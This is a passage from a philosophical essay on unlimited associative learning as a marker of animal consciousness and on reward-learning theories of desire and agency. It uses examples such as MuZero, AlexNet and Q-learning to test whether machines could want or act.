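An animal with UAL can go on learning about new combinations of stimuli and actions, and can build further learning on the results. The name comes from an analogy with heredity. DNA can vary in more ways than real lineages will ever produce, and Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, make a similar claim about what an animal could learn in its lifetime. Suppose an animal can tell apart ten colours, ten shapes and ten smells, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. If each combination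 could be good or bad, there are 2^1000 possible sets of lessons, a number with more than 300 digits. The animal will learn only a tiny part of what it could, and its inheritance doesn't fix which part.

### What an animal with UAL can do

An animal with UAL can learn about a new combination of features as a unit, as honey bees do with visual patterns. A pattern is new if it neither triggers a reflex nor has any earlier association with reward. To check that an animal has learned about the combination itself, an experimenter can reward blue alone and yellow alone but never the two together. An animal that added up the values of the parts would expect the most reward from the pair. UAL also covers learning new patterns of action, which Jablonka, Ginsburg and Bronfman attribute to octopuses in *Consciousness as we know it*.

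Animals can also learn to link events separated by a gap in time. A rabbit can learn to blink at a tone even if the tone stops shortly before a puff of air hits its eye, so its body must retain some trace of the tone during the silence. Psychologists call this trace conditioning. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, impairs it.

In second-order learning, an animal learns about a new stimulus because it is paired with one the animal has already learned about. For example, a fruit fly that has learned that one smell predicts a shock can learn to avoid a second smell that has been paired with the first smell but never with the shock. Repeating this step could produce long chains of associations.

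Finally, the animal can change the value of what it has learned. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food then becomes unattractive, the rat soon stops pressing. Outcome devaluation experiments test this ability, which is the one most closely connected with desire. A rat with only Thorndike's links from stimulus to response would keep pressing until it learned from further presses to stop.

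Jablonka, Ginsburg and Bronfman's earlier definition required only compound stimuli or actions, novelty and second-order learning, though they thought these already depended on flexible values. By 2020 the definition also included revaluing and time gaps.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, go further, arguing that the UAL abilities together imply goal-directed behaviour. They borrow their standard from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who require that the animal represent both the connection between its action and the outcome, and the outcome as a goal. This inference seems too quick. If nectar moves from blue flowers to yellow ones, a bee might weaken one habit and strengthen another without representing nectar as a goal. Fast relearning shows that values are flexible, but to show that an animal acts for the outcome, we need to see its behaviour change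 when the outcome's value changes, before it has had a chance to relearn the action. UAL therefore implies desires directed at outcomes only if its definition includes this strict kind of revaluing.

### The architecture behind the learning

Birch and colleagues' 2021 model of the minimal architecture has five parts. Sensory, motor, memory and evaluation units each process their own kind of information, and two-way connections link them to a central association unit. For example, when a bee lands on an unfamiliar flower, the sensory unit combines the flower's colour, shape and smell into one pattern, which the association unit connects with the act of landing. If the bee finds nectar, the evaluation unit marks the combination as good and the memory unit stores it. The next time the bee sees such a flower, the stored pattern lets it predict nectar before it lands. If that flower is empty,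 the prediction error, which is the mismatch between prediction and result, goes back to the association unit and changes what the bee expects.

In 2021 the model allowed for this sort of prediction but did not require it. By 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg considered it mandatory, arguing that an animal relying on incoming signals alone has too many possibilities to search through.

Ginsburg and Jablonka model their argument from this architecture to consciousness on one about the origin of life. The chemist Tibor Gánti listed features that together suffice for life, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, then looked for one property that requires them all and chose unlimited heredity. Ginsburg and Jablonka likewise list features that they think most researchers would accept as together sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. Birch and colleagues give eight: sharing of information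 across the brain, perception of whole objects, selective attention, representation of the world and the body, integration over time, evaluation, agency, and a distinction between self and other.

They then argue that UAL needs at least a basic form of each. An animal can't learn about a black-and-yellow buzzing thing unless it combines the colours with the buzz. It also can't learn the consequences of its actions if it confuses those consequences with events it didn't cause. The central unit also resembles a global workspace, which, according to one leading theory of consciousness, gathers information from many brain systems and broadcasts it back to them.

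### Which animals have it

Birch and colleagues conjecture that UAL exists in most vertebrates, in some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The evidence is patchy. Researchers have found second-order learning, trace conditioning and discrimination of new compound stimuli in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. As far as Birch and colleagues knew in 2020, nobody had tested whether any of these animals could combine these abilities by learning a second-order association about a compound stimulus across a time gap.

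The case for insects is weaker. Bees and flies have learned about compounds by sight, but their second-order learning involved smells. Smells linger, so it is hard to be sure that the trace experiments left a gap between the smell and the outcome. Birch and colleagues concede that sight and smell might rely on different mechanisms that both fall short of UAL. Jablonka and Ginsburg wrote in 2025 that UAL had been found in all tested vertebrates. Unless those tests examined the abilities together, it would be safer to say that the components of UAL had been found.

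*Aplysia*, segmented worms and nematodes can form associations, but Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that their learning is too limited to count as open-ended. That assessment could easily change, because a pond snail has shown second-order learning with simple tastes, and Birch and colleagues knew of no experiments that had tested such animals on compound stimuli.

*Consciousness in Jawless Fishes* compares Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory with a rival based mostly on brain features, such as sensory maps and many levels of processing. Both theories identify vertebrates, some arthropods and cephalopods as conscious. This agreement gives some support to the grouping, but the theories are not entirely independent, because the rival also counts a kind of instrumental learning as a sign of feeling.

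### Goals, felt needs and desires

Ginsburg and Jablonka write much more about the goals of whole animals than about what makes a particular state a desire. In a set of slides titled *The Teleological Transitions in Evolution*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2019) distinguish three kinds of goal. In their account, the goals of merely living things are self-maintenance and reproduction, and fitness measures their success. Experiencing animals also seek to satisfy felt needs. Their values are feelings that belong to the individual's lifetime, whereas the values of merely living things belong to the history of the lineage. Humans add abstract ideas such as justice and beauty. Jablonka and Ginsburg also quote Aristotle's argument that any creature with sensation can feel pleasure and pain, and so has desire.

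In *Learning and the Evolution of Conscious Agents*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2022) connect the transition to experience with changes in agency, values and goals. They restate this in their 2024 reply, writing that the goal of sentience is "to define and satisfy felt needs". They mention desire most directly in their slides with Bronfman, where they describe consciousness as a system whose ends are "the desires that the animal strives to fulfil".

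A felt need can differ from the bodily need behind it. An antelope's thirst goes away many minutes before drinking has restored its salt balance, which is useful if predators surround the water hole. During those minutes, the antelope's behavior follows the feeling rather than the bodily need. Jablonka and Ginsburg use the example to show that mental representations can briefly differ from the body's physiological state. The example also suggests a role for learning, because they count the perceived predictors of satisfaction among an animal's new goals. Although the antelope doesn't have to learn to be thirsty, it may have to learn which track leads to water, and the track can then become a goal.

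Trestman (2023), in *Energy and Expectation*, reads the 2022 article as tying consciousness closely to goal-directed behaviour, which fits what Ginsburg and Jablonka say elsewhere. The claim that only animals with unlimited associative learning have desires of their own needs the further premise that desires must be felt, because Ginsburg and Jablonka allow that organisms without feelings have goals. The most widely held theory of desire doesn't require feeling, so that premise needs an argument.

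### Whether UAL makes desires or reveals them

As a marker, UAL is only evidence that an animal has felt desires. But Ginsburg and Jablonka also say that the processes underlying UAL constitute consciousness. They compare this with the heart, whose pumping consists in what its muscle cells do together and is not a by-product of it. So the underlying architecture makes an animal a subject with felt needs, and open-ended learning shows an observer that the architecture is present.

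A newborn feels hungry before it has stored enough memories to show unlimited associative learning (UAL), because it is born with a brain that evolved under selection for this kind of learning. In their slides with Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka compare this case to human red blood cells, which lose their nuclei, and with them the machinery of heredity, but stay alive for about 120 days.

Inherited preferences support the same point. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue in their 2025 article that the peacock's tail could evolve only because peahens could perceive, compare and evaluate such patterns, and they describe such choices as driven by desires. They also suggest that these preferences began with learning and later became partly genetic. If so, a peahen could inherit a desire that her ancestors learned.

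Dretske's view is almost the reverse of this. His test is recruitment, which a sea slug can pass while failing Ginsburg and Jablonka's. A baby's inborn crying fails his test, as other instinctive behaviour does, though he could grant the baby a pure desire for milk. For Ginsburg and Jablonka, hunger is a felt need from the start. The two theories agree about the rat with the lamp and lever, but for different reasons. Learning about a single lamp hardly requires the special abilities of unlimited associative learning, so the rat meets Ginsburg and Jablonka's test because it has those abilities, not because it used them here.

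Ginsburg and Jablonka are therefore closest to the weakest version of the threshold claim, on which learning is only evidence. In their theory, it is evidence of an integrated system that evaluates outcomes from a stable point of view. Such a system is a better candidate than learning history for explaining why a baby wants milk, but it explains less about why a trained rat's purpose is the rat's own, the question Dretske's appeal to history addressed.

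Birch and colleagues insist that UAL is only a positive marker of consciousness. Its absence doesn't show that an animal lacks consciousness, so UAL isn't strictly a threshold. Jablonka and Ginsburg do say that organisms with nothing like the UAL architecture are unlikely to be sentient, including plants, fungi and some animals, such as jellyfish and their relatives. But they expect grey areas.

### Doubts about the marker

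Many critics think UAL is too strict a criterion for minimal consciousness. The biologist Louis Irwin proposes that minimal consciousness needs only the perception of unified objects, selective attention and a sense of self, and that the other features on the list came later. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that Irwin's three features depend on the others. For example, an animal can't unify sights and smells unless different brain systems share information and hold it for a moment.

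This reply can be partly tested. Birch and colleagues predict that if the features form one system, brain damage that impairs trace conditioning should also impair the other components of UAL. They also predict that the components will tend to develop together in individuals and occur together across species.

In *The metaphysics of living consciousness*, Meincke argues from metabolism and agency for a more inclusive notion of consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg read Meincke as assuming that if something matters to an organism, the organism must experience it as mattering. They see no reason to accept this assumption, and ask what it would then mean for a living bacterium to be unconscious.

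Other critics think UAL demands too little. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey would accept it as a marker of intelligent access to information but not of feeling, which he attributes only to some birds and mammals. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal hold that a mental state is conscious only if its subject has a thought about it. Birch and colleagues ask what happens if someone sees a blue sky but thinks they are seeing a red one. If the experience is blue, the thought seems to contribute nothing to it. If the experience is red, our thoughts would have to be as fine-grained as our experiences, but people can see far more colours than they have concepts for.

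Masciari and Carruthers object that even if the full human versions of the eight features suffice for consciousness, nobody agrees on how far they can be simplified. Birch and colleagues answer that removing language, inner speech, planning and similar extras leaves something like the UAL architecture, which still suffices. They cite adults who temporarily lost language and later reported having been conscious during that time. These reports are decent evidence about language, but not much evidence about whether a fly's version of the architecture is enough.

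These last three objections count against UAL as a marker of desire only if desires must be felt. An octopus could pursue food flexibly even if Humphrey were right that it feels nothing. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Elizabeth Irvine raise an objection that applies either way. They suspect that the theory overrates learning and underrates the real-time control of action, which requires a moving animal to distinguish the changes it causes from those it doesn't. Birch and colleagues reply that an architecture that evolved partly for learning can do other things too, and they grant that its effects on real-time action may have mattered more in the Cambrian period, when most animal groups appeared. If so, learning may not be what makes an animal an agent, or the best evidence that it is one.

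Experiments on people raise a further difficulty. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, Birch's review of the 2019 book, notes that people can learn a surprising amount from stimuli they don't consciously perceive, including through some fear conditioning. So some kinds of learning can't serve as markers of consciousness. The theory predicts that unconscious learning will fail for new compound stimuli, and Jablonka and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Öhman and Soares as support. When the experimenters masked pictures so that people didn't consciously see them, angry faces could still produce conditioning, but flowers and mushrooms could not.

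More recent results suggest a lower threshold. Skora and Scott reported in 2023 that people can't do even simple instrumental learning when masking keeps them unaware of the stimuli. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge two possible explanations. Human consciousness may get involved in tasks that don't require it, as it does when we feel ourselves blink. Or simple instrumental learning may indicate consciousness because it is more complex than it looks. The second explanation would lower their threshold towards Dretske's, perhaps enough to include the sea slugs that can learn from the results of what they do.

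### What a machine with UAL would need

DeepMind's program MuZero learned to play chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games. In *The origin of consciousness*, Ginsburg and Jablonka consider it no more conscious than a washing machine, and conclude that learning alone is not sufficient for consciousness.

Even a machine with UAL wouldn't refute their theory. Birch and colleagues argued in 2020 that conscious animals might one day design a system that learns in this way but lacks most of the eight features. Its UAL would be derived, because it would depend on animals having evolved UAL first. They compare it with a computer virus, which can copy itself but exists only because living things came first. UAL can therefore remain a marker for evolved animals, but it is uninformative about machines, so passing the same tests as a rat would not show that a machine had felt needs.

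Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, set stricter requirements for such a machine. In their view, no one had yet built an AI that could learn across all domains. They argue that domain-general learning requires the dynamics of a UAL architecture. Those dynamics require high sensitivity to the environment and an ultimate value, such as self-persistence, that gives all the machine's behaviour a shared context. The machine might also need soft materials that respond to many conditions, and a body and behaviour that develop together in stages. They suggest that meeting these requirements would bring engineers closer to a sentient machine.

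This is hard to reconcile with the idea of derived UAL. If open-ended learning in a machine could come without most of the features of consciousness, it doesn't require the full architecture. If it does require the architecture, finding it in a machine should be some evidence of consciousness. The two papers have different authors, and Birch and colleagues say that the three of them don't agree on everything.

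The ultimate value is the requirement most relevant to wanting. An animal that must choose between eating and hiding needs some way to compare them, and a value that ranks everything would provide one. It is less clear why that value should resemble self-persistence. A machine with a single reward score could also make comparisons, although it would have no stake in the score beyond its training. Perhaps self-persistence seems special because a system could have that purpose even if no one else cared about the result. But a designer who built it in would still have chosen it, just as natural selection accounts for an animal's hunger.

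In their 2025 article, Jablonka and Ginsburg again state the marker claim for living organisms. Even if a present-day model met every condition for UAL, the theory would not imply that it had felt needs.

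## Desire as a product of reward learning: Arpaly, Schroeder and Butlin

Dretske thought hunger is a desire for food because it makes food reinforcing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he didn't turn this idea into a complete theory of desire. Timothy Schroeder, his former doctoral student, did so in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), then developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their reward theory, to desire something is for one's learning system to treat it as a reward. Butlin also connects wanting with reward learning, but his condition concerns how an agent came to behave as it does.

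### Treating something as a reward

In ordinary speech, a reward is usually something a person has earned. Arpaly and Schroeder use the word for anything that triggers a certain kind of learning, the kind that makes a rat press a lever more often. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes two calculations behind this learning, which run all the time. One estimates how much reward the organism is about to get, given what it perceives and thinks. The other registers how much it is getting now. The learning signal is the difference:

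error = reward received − reward expected

A positive error makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely in future, and a negative error makes it less likely. Schroeder thinks the dopamine system in the midbrain does this in mammals, though Pober notes that some neuroscientists disagree.

In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a positive learning signal. On the reward theory, Juan therefore wanted the smile, or something that came with it. He may have wanted his partner's approval for its own sake, which would be an intrinsic desire. The smile would then be one form of approval, and Arpaly and Schroeder call the desire for it a realizer desire. Their theory covers only intrinsic desires, because they think all other desires result from combining intrinsic desires with beliefs.

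Schroeder identifies Juan's desire for approval with a lasting arrangement in the brain, under which any representation of approval that occurs will contribute to a reward signal. The desire can't be the momentary burst of dopamine, because Juan still wants approval when he is asleep. Pober compares the arrangement to a light bulb that stays wired to its switch whether or not it is lit.

### Why action and pleasure are not the essence of desire

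On the most common theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Schroeder's main objection, according to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that intentions and habits also move people to act. He also points to desires that seem unrelated to action. Someone might wish never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do.

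Arpaly and Schroeder also discuss Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't enjoy this or want to hear anything, and he can't give a reason for it. Arpaly and Schroeder agree with Quinn that he has no desire to turn on radios, although he is disposed to do it.

The philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued that desires are episodes of pleasure, and that these episodes are releases of dopamine. Schroeder agrees that the dopamine system underlies both action and pleasure, but holds that pleasure is one of the system's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some drugs cause pleasure without going through this system, and that rats that have lost it still seem to enjoy tastes. Schroeder adds that mild depression seems to dull pleasure more than it dulls desire.

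These arguments treat desire as a natural kind. People recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists found out what it was. Similarly, Arpaly and Schroeder start from the familiar effects of desire on action, feeling and attention, look for their common cause in the brain, and conclude that this cause is what desire is. One advantage of this view is that a desire can keep the same strength while its effects vary. A sleepy father may do less for his daughter than he would when wide awake, but still want her to be well just as much.

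The method also implies that a creature that could represent the weather and learn in the right way might want sunny days even if it could never move or feel anything. Arpaly and Schroeder know their theory is odd. Koi, in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, quotes their admission that unconsciously responding to something as a reward "does not sound very much like intrinsically desiring" it. They answer that people sometimes discover surprising facts about familiar things.

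That answer depends on the comparison with water. Water on a planet so cold that it never melts is still water because of its chemistry, whereas an umbrella is an umbrella because of what it can do. If desire is more like an umbrella, finding the brain mechanism behind human desires doesn't show that the same mechanism would be a desire in a creature where it never led to action or feeling.

### A defence of the motivational theory

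Pineda-Oliva (2021) defends the common motivational theory in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, adding that perceptions and memories, as well as beliefs, can guide action.

The theory then has to distinguish desires from habits and intentions. Pineda-Oliva has had a habit since childhood of pacing up and down on the phone, and the same movement always follows when the phone rings. A desire to visit Canada is much less rigid, since many situations can prompt it and it can lead to many actions. Intentions differ from desires because they guide an action while it is going on. They also can't conflict in the way desires can, since nobody can intend both to go to Canada in August and to stay at home, though it is easy to want both. These differences seem real, and they answer Schroeder's objection, but the theory needs a longer definition to include them.

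Pineda-Oliva accepts that Radioman wants to turn on radios. People do some things just for their own sake, such as watching a bird fly past. Suppose Radioman were instead disposed to be in noisy places, so that in a quiet room he would turn on a radio, open the windows to let in the traffic noise, or sing. We would readily say he wanted noise. If he also said he hated all this, he would have a desire he wanted not to have, as some addicts do.

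The noise example is convincing, but it changes the case, because the man who sings when he can't find a radio is pursuing an outcome, whereas the original Radioman may just have an elaborate tic. The example may therefore show that desires have to be flexible, rather than that any disposition counts as a desire. Radioman doesn't clearly support the reward theory either. Pober raises the possibility of a Radioman whose reward system does respond to radios coming on. Arpaly and Schroeder would apparently have to say that this man wants to turn them on, though he would be just as puzzling as the original.

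Part of the disagreement is about which state should be called a desire. Pineda-Oliva argues that desires typically end when people believe they have got what they wanted. Once you have asked your boss for a raise, you no longer want to ask. A liking for chocolate persists after you eat some, so on this view it is a tendency to form desires rather than a desire itself. Pineda-Oliva uses this point against theories on which desiring something is seeing it as good, and doesn't apply it to the reward theory. But Arpaly and Schroeder's standing desires look a lot like the liking for chocolate.

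The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related complaint about hunger. Because appetite comes and goes, Schroeder classifies desires for food as instrumental to a lasting, intrinsic desire for the body to stay near certain levels of blood sugar, salt and so on. The reviewer finds it hard to believe that a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to this, and that seems right. Wanting a roll when hungry is about as clear a case of desire as there is. The reward theory explains what someone cares about over the years better than it explains what they want at the moment.

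### Expected and received reward

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identified them with the wrong states. In one of his examples, Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it far too sweet. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but tries some to be polite, and loves them. If desire depends on what the system treats as a reward once received, it seems Homer didn't want the bar and Marge had wanted frog legs all along.

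Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the Milky Way bar would provide it. They could also say that Marge might have wanted things that taste like chicken without knowing that frog legs do. Pober admits that they could reply this way, but he thinks the simplest description is that Homer very much wanted that Milky Way.

Pober's stronger argument is that desires move people before they get what they want, whereas the calculation of received reward responds only once they get it. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. Early in training, their dopamine cells became more active when the juice arrived. Later, the cells responded to the light instead of the juice, which the monkeys now expected. Pober therefore holds that to want juice is to be set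 up so that signs of juice produce the dopamine signal.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it, arguing that predictions can be true or false but desires can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, for example that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If it turns out cloudy, you should give up the belief, but you can keep the desire, and if you had a machine that controlled the weather, you should use it.

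This reply deals with the objection about truth, but the argument from timing proves less than Pober thinks. The light came to excite the monkeys only because juice was already rewarding to them. Whatever made juice rewarding was in place before any arrived, so it could also help explain the pressing. Homer's craving for the bar may well be a prediction, but such predictions depend on something like Arpaly and Schroeder's standing desires.

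The choice between the two versions affects how much blame addicts deserve. *In Praise of Desire*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, recounts Arpaly and Schroeder's comparison of two parents who leave their infants in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch football. Most people would condemn the cocaine user slightly less. Arpaly and Schroeder explain this by saying that habit and inflated predictions of reward drive addicts harder than their desires do. The reviewer suspects that the cravings simply show how strong the desire is. On Pober's version, the inflated predictions are part of the desire, so they can't excuse the addict in this way.

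The same reviewer doubts that all desires are in the reward system. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose motivation, and rats bred without a working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds them or gives them caffeine. Arpaly and Schroeder count the evidence from Parkinson's in their favour. But these effects could occur even if some desires were outside the reward system. Perhaps those desires come from judgments about what is best and need dopamine only to produce action.

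### Whether learning has to happen

The reward theory doesn't require a creature to be learning in order to have a desire. When the juice arrives exactly as the trained monkeys expect, the prediction error is zero and they learn nothing from it, but presumably they still want juice. The theory doesn't require past learning either. If a newborn's brain is already set up to treat milk as a reward, the newborn already wants milk.

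On this theory, a desire requires a reward signal, or at least an arrangement that would produce one. Computing a number is not enough, since a bathroom scale does that too. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder holds that a signal is a reward signal because it follows the rules for guiding reinforcement learning. Learning therefore enters the theory as part of what makes a signal a reward signal.

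Suppose a drug stops all changes in the connections between a man's brain cells for an hour but doesn't affect his reward signals. In Schroeder's 2004 formulation, desiring something only requires that representations of it would contribute to reward signals, so the man still wants what he wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes desiring something as using representations of it "to drive reward-based learning", which suggests that his desires are gone until the drug wears off. The 2004 formulation seems better, because the man would still ask for water when thirsty, and Schroeder already allows that people keep their desires under anaesthetic. But if a signal had never had any role in learning, there would be no reason to call it a reward signal.

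Arpaly and Schroeder's theory requires a signal of the kind that guides learning, but learning itself need not occur. The theory also doesn't specify which desires are really the agent's own. Koi points out that people can learn to want whatever their circumstances allow, and that the reward system doesn't distinguish these desires from authentic ones. Koi suggests they could reply that the distinction is unnecessary, or that it depends on facts other than the nature of desire. Either way, a theory on which learning makes a desire one's own has to add something to theirs.

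### The AlexNet objection

Unlike Arpaly and Schroeder, Butlin thinks a history of learning is essential to agency, but he argues that Dretske required the wrong kind of learning. AlexNet, the image classifier, meets Dretske's conditions, because its training recruits the pattern that correlates with pandas to produce the answer "panda".

AlexNet's answers should therefore be actions, just as the rat's lever presses are. Butlin finds this hard to accept, since AlexNet classifies images but doesn't pursue anything. He also finds it striking that Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning. Yet *Explaining Behavior* had already discussed networks that learn.

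The objection seems to stand even when desire is taken into account. A defender of Dretske could say that the rat pressed the lever because it was hungry, not just because it saw the lamp, and that AlexNet has nothing like hunger. But Dretske's own definition of a pure desire makes this reply difficult. In AlexNet's training, a match with the correct label strengthens whatever produced the match, so by that definition AlexNet wants to match labels.

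For Butlin, what AlexNet lacks is a way to learn from where its outputs lead. Since its answers don't affect later pictures, it can't learn to give one for the sake of what comes later. On his "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It produces at least some outputs selectively, depending on its inputs, because of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about which inputs follow which outputs influences it, and it has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with the environment.

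A robot programmed to get through one particular maze makes each turn for the sake of later ones, but it hasn't learned to. AlexNet has learned to classify images, but it doesn't make any classification for the sake of later ones. Butlin adds that the two features have to be connected. Suppose engineers record the best move in every situation in a game and use supervised learning to train a network to copy these moves. The network has learned, and its moves help it later in the game. But the training only compared each move with the recorded one, regardless of where the moves led. Butlin concludes that the network isn't an agent, even if it plays exactly like one.

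### How credit passes back to earlier actions

One learning method that meets the second condition is Q-learning, which DQN used to learn Atari games. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The system multiplies the error by a number called the learning rate and adds the result to its old estimate.

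Suppose that a rat learned in this way. In state 1, it can eat a crumb, which pays 1 and ends the episode. It can also press a lever, which pays nothing but puts a large pellet in a tray. That is state 2, where eating the pellet pays 10 and ends the episode. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and all the estimates start at 0. If the rat updates each estimate once, starting with state 2, it gets:

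- Eating the pellet: 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5
- Pressing the lever: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25
- Eating the crumb: 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

Pressing already has a higher value than eating the crumb, although pressing itself has never produced an immediate reward. Its value comes from the state it leads to. If the rat had updated the value of pressing before it had ever eaten a pellet, that value would still be 0, lower than the value of eating the crumb. With enough practice, the three estimates approach 10, 9 and 1. With a discount factor of 0, the value of pressing would stay at 0 because the rat would learn only from immediate rewards.

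Butlin excludes systems that solve only "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. In these problems, a system learns which of several options brings the most reward, but its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. Whether a system is excluded can therefore depend on how one divides up its task. If the lever dropped the pellet straight into the rat's mouth, pressing would be rewarded at once and the rat's task would be much like a bandit problem. It is hard to believe that the distance from the lever to the tray decides whether the rat is an agent. Butlin can reply that the test is whether the rat's way of learning can handle sequences, even if a particular task doesn't require it to. That seems the best reading of his second condition.

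Credit also doesn't have to pass back one step at a time. In Monte Carlo control, the system runs through many complete episodes and averages the reward that followed each action in each state. It never represents which state an action leads to, but those states still affect the averages, so Butlin counts it as an agent. He doesn't count a system that plans with a model its programmer supplied, since it has learned nothing. A system that starts out acting at random gradually becomes an agent as learning comes to explain more of what it does. Butlin holds that it remains an agent if engineers then stop its learning. He also holds that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent.

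Butlin connects this kind of learning with goals. Training can give functions to parts of a network, as natural selection gave one to the heart. But the whole system acts over an episode, so success over the episode is a standard for the whole system. For Butlin, a goal is a standard of this kind. A system can have one without having an outcome in mind, and his definition covers habits. The Q-learning rat stores a high value for pressing but no record that pressing produces a pellet, so it could have a goal in Butlin's sense without any state directed at the pellet, much like the rat in Thorndike's theory.

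Agency on Butlin's view and desire on the reward theory can therefore each occur without the other. The motionless creature that wants sunny days has desires on the reward theory, but it never acts, so it isn't an agent. Q-learning is enough for agency, but if the reward is just a number supplied from outside, the system may not represent anything as a reward, and so may have no desires in Schroeder's sense.

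### Searching ahead

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further, arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". R-Max, a method he discussed in 2022, searches ahead in this way. The system learns one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward from every possible sequence of actions, up to a fixed number of steps.

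A rat that searches ahead and a Q-learning rat behave differently when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose both have practised until their estimates settled, and then the pellets become worthless. Once the first rat's model includes this change, the rat compares 0 for pressing the lever with 1 for the crumb and takes the crumb. The Q-learning rat still has a value of 9 for pressing. If it updates its estimates as it goes, it will press the lever and eat a worthless pellet six more times before it values the crumb more.

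A natural explanation of the first rat's choices is that it pressed because pressing produced pellets and pellets were worth having. This is close to an explanation by belief and desire, and the Q-learning rat has nothing that corresponds to the belief. But the explanation seems to fit the first rat mainly because it searches. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the essence of agency to be a similar ability, modelling what would result from one's actions. If that is right, learning may matter mainly as the usual way to get a good model. Butlin had considered defining action by reasoning in the moment, but objected that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much of it, although they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

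### Learning and control

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives a different argument for why learning matters. An agent must control what it does, which requires that the mechanism producing its behaviour belong to it. Räz argues that a mechanism comes to belong to an agent only through learning, so agency requires learning.

His example is a simple program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves, and the program has to block the attacker by moving the same way. At first the program has no information about what the arrows mean, and both moves have a weight of 1 for each arrow. The chance of choosing a move is its share of the total weight for that arrow. Each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the move the program used. After one success with the right arrow, the chance of the correct response to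 that arrow is 2/3, and after eight it is 9/10, if the program forgets nothing.

Räz compares this program with two others. One has the correct responses built in, so it plays perfectly from the start, but its designers decided everything it does. The other moves at random and never changes, so nobody controls what it does. The learning program starts out like the random one, but its later probabilities come from its own experience rather than from its designers or chance, and Räz is willing to call them its reasons in a very rudimentary sense. If the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the learning program can adapt. Versions in which earlier learning gradually fades do worse at first but recover faster.

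By Butlin's standard, even this program probably isn't an agent, because the reward for each move comes immediately and the move doesn't affect which arrow comes next. Räz grants that it falls well short of full agency. The designers also chose the program's structure and learning rule, so its later behaviour is easy to predict. Räz suggests giving such programs more influence over both. Control would then be a matter of degree, and someone would still have to choose the first learning rule for even the most independent program.

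The built-in program is a persuasive example because somebody chose its responses. We can learn less from it about mechanisms that nobody chose, such as the ones animals are born with. Räz applies his thesis to these too, and says that his readers were not agents at birth. But on the reward theory, newborns may already have desires, such as a desire for milk.

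## The case that no learning is needed

If a newborn already wants milk, learning can't be what makes a state a desire. Philosophers who accept this disagree about what does. Some think a desire still needs the right history, which evolution or an engineer can supply. Others think only the agent's present organisation matters, however it came about.

### Evolution and design as substitutes for learning

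On Dretske's account, learning coordinates two facts about the rat's inner state: it correlates with the lamp being on, and it causes pressing, which brings food only when the lamp is on. As Butlin reports it, Dennett's objection in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991) is that it isn't clear why learning has to do this when evolution or design could. In a passage Lalor quotes, Dennett grants that meanings can't directly make anything happen and can only be in "reliable pre-established harmony" with brain structures that do.

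Three imaginary rats press a lever when a lamp comes on. The first learned to do it. The second inherited the connection from ancestors that lived among lamps and levers for thousands of generations and ate better if they pressed in the light. A surgeon wired the third, knowing that the lever works only when the lamp is on. In all three, the lamp state causes pressing because pressing in the light brings food. But the food that explains the connection is food the rat itself ate in the first case, food its ancestors ate in the second, and food the surgeon foresaw in the third. Dretske thinks this difference decides whether a rat has a reason of its own, and Dennett objects that he needs to say why.

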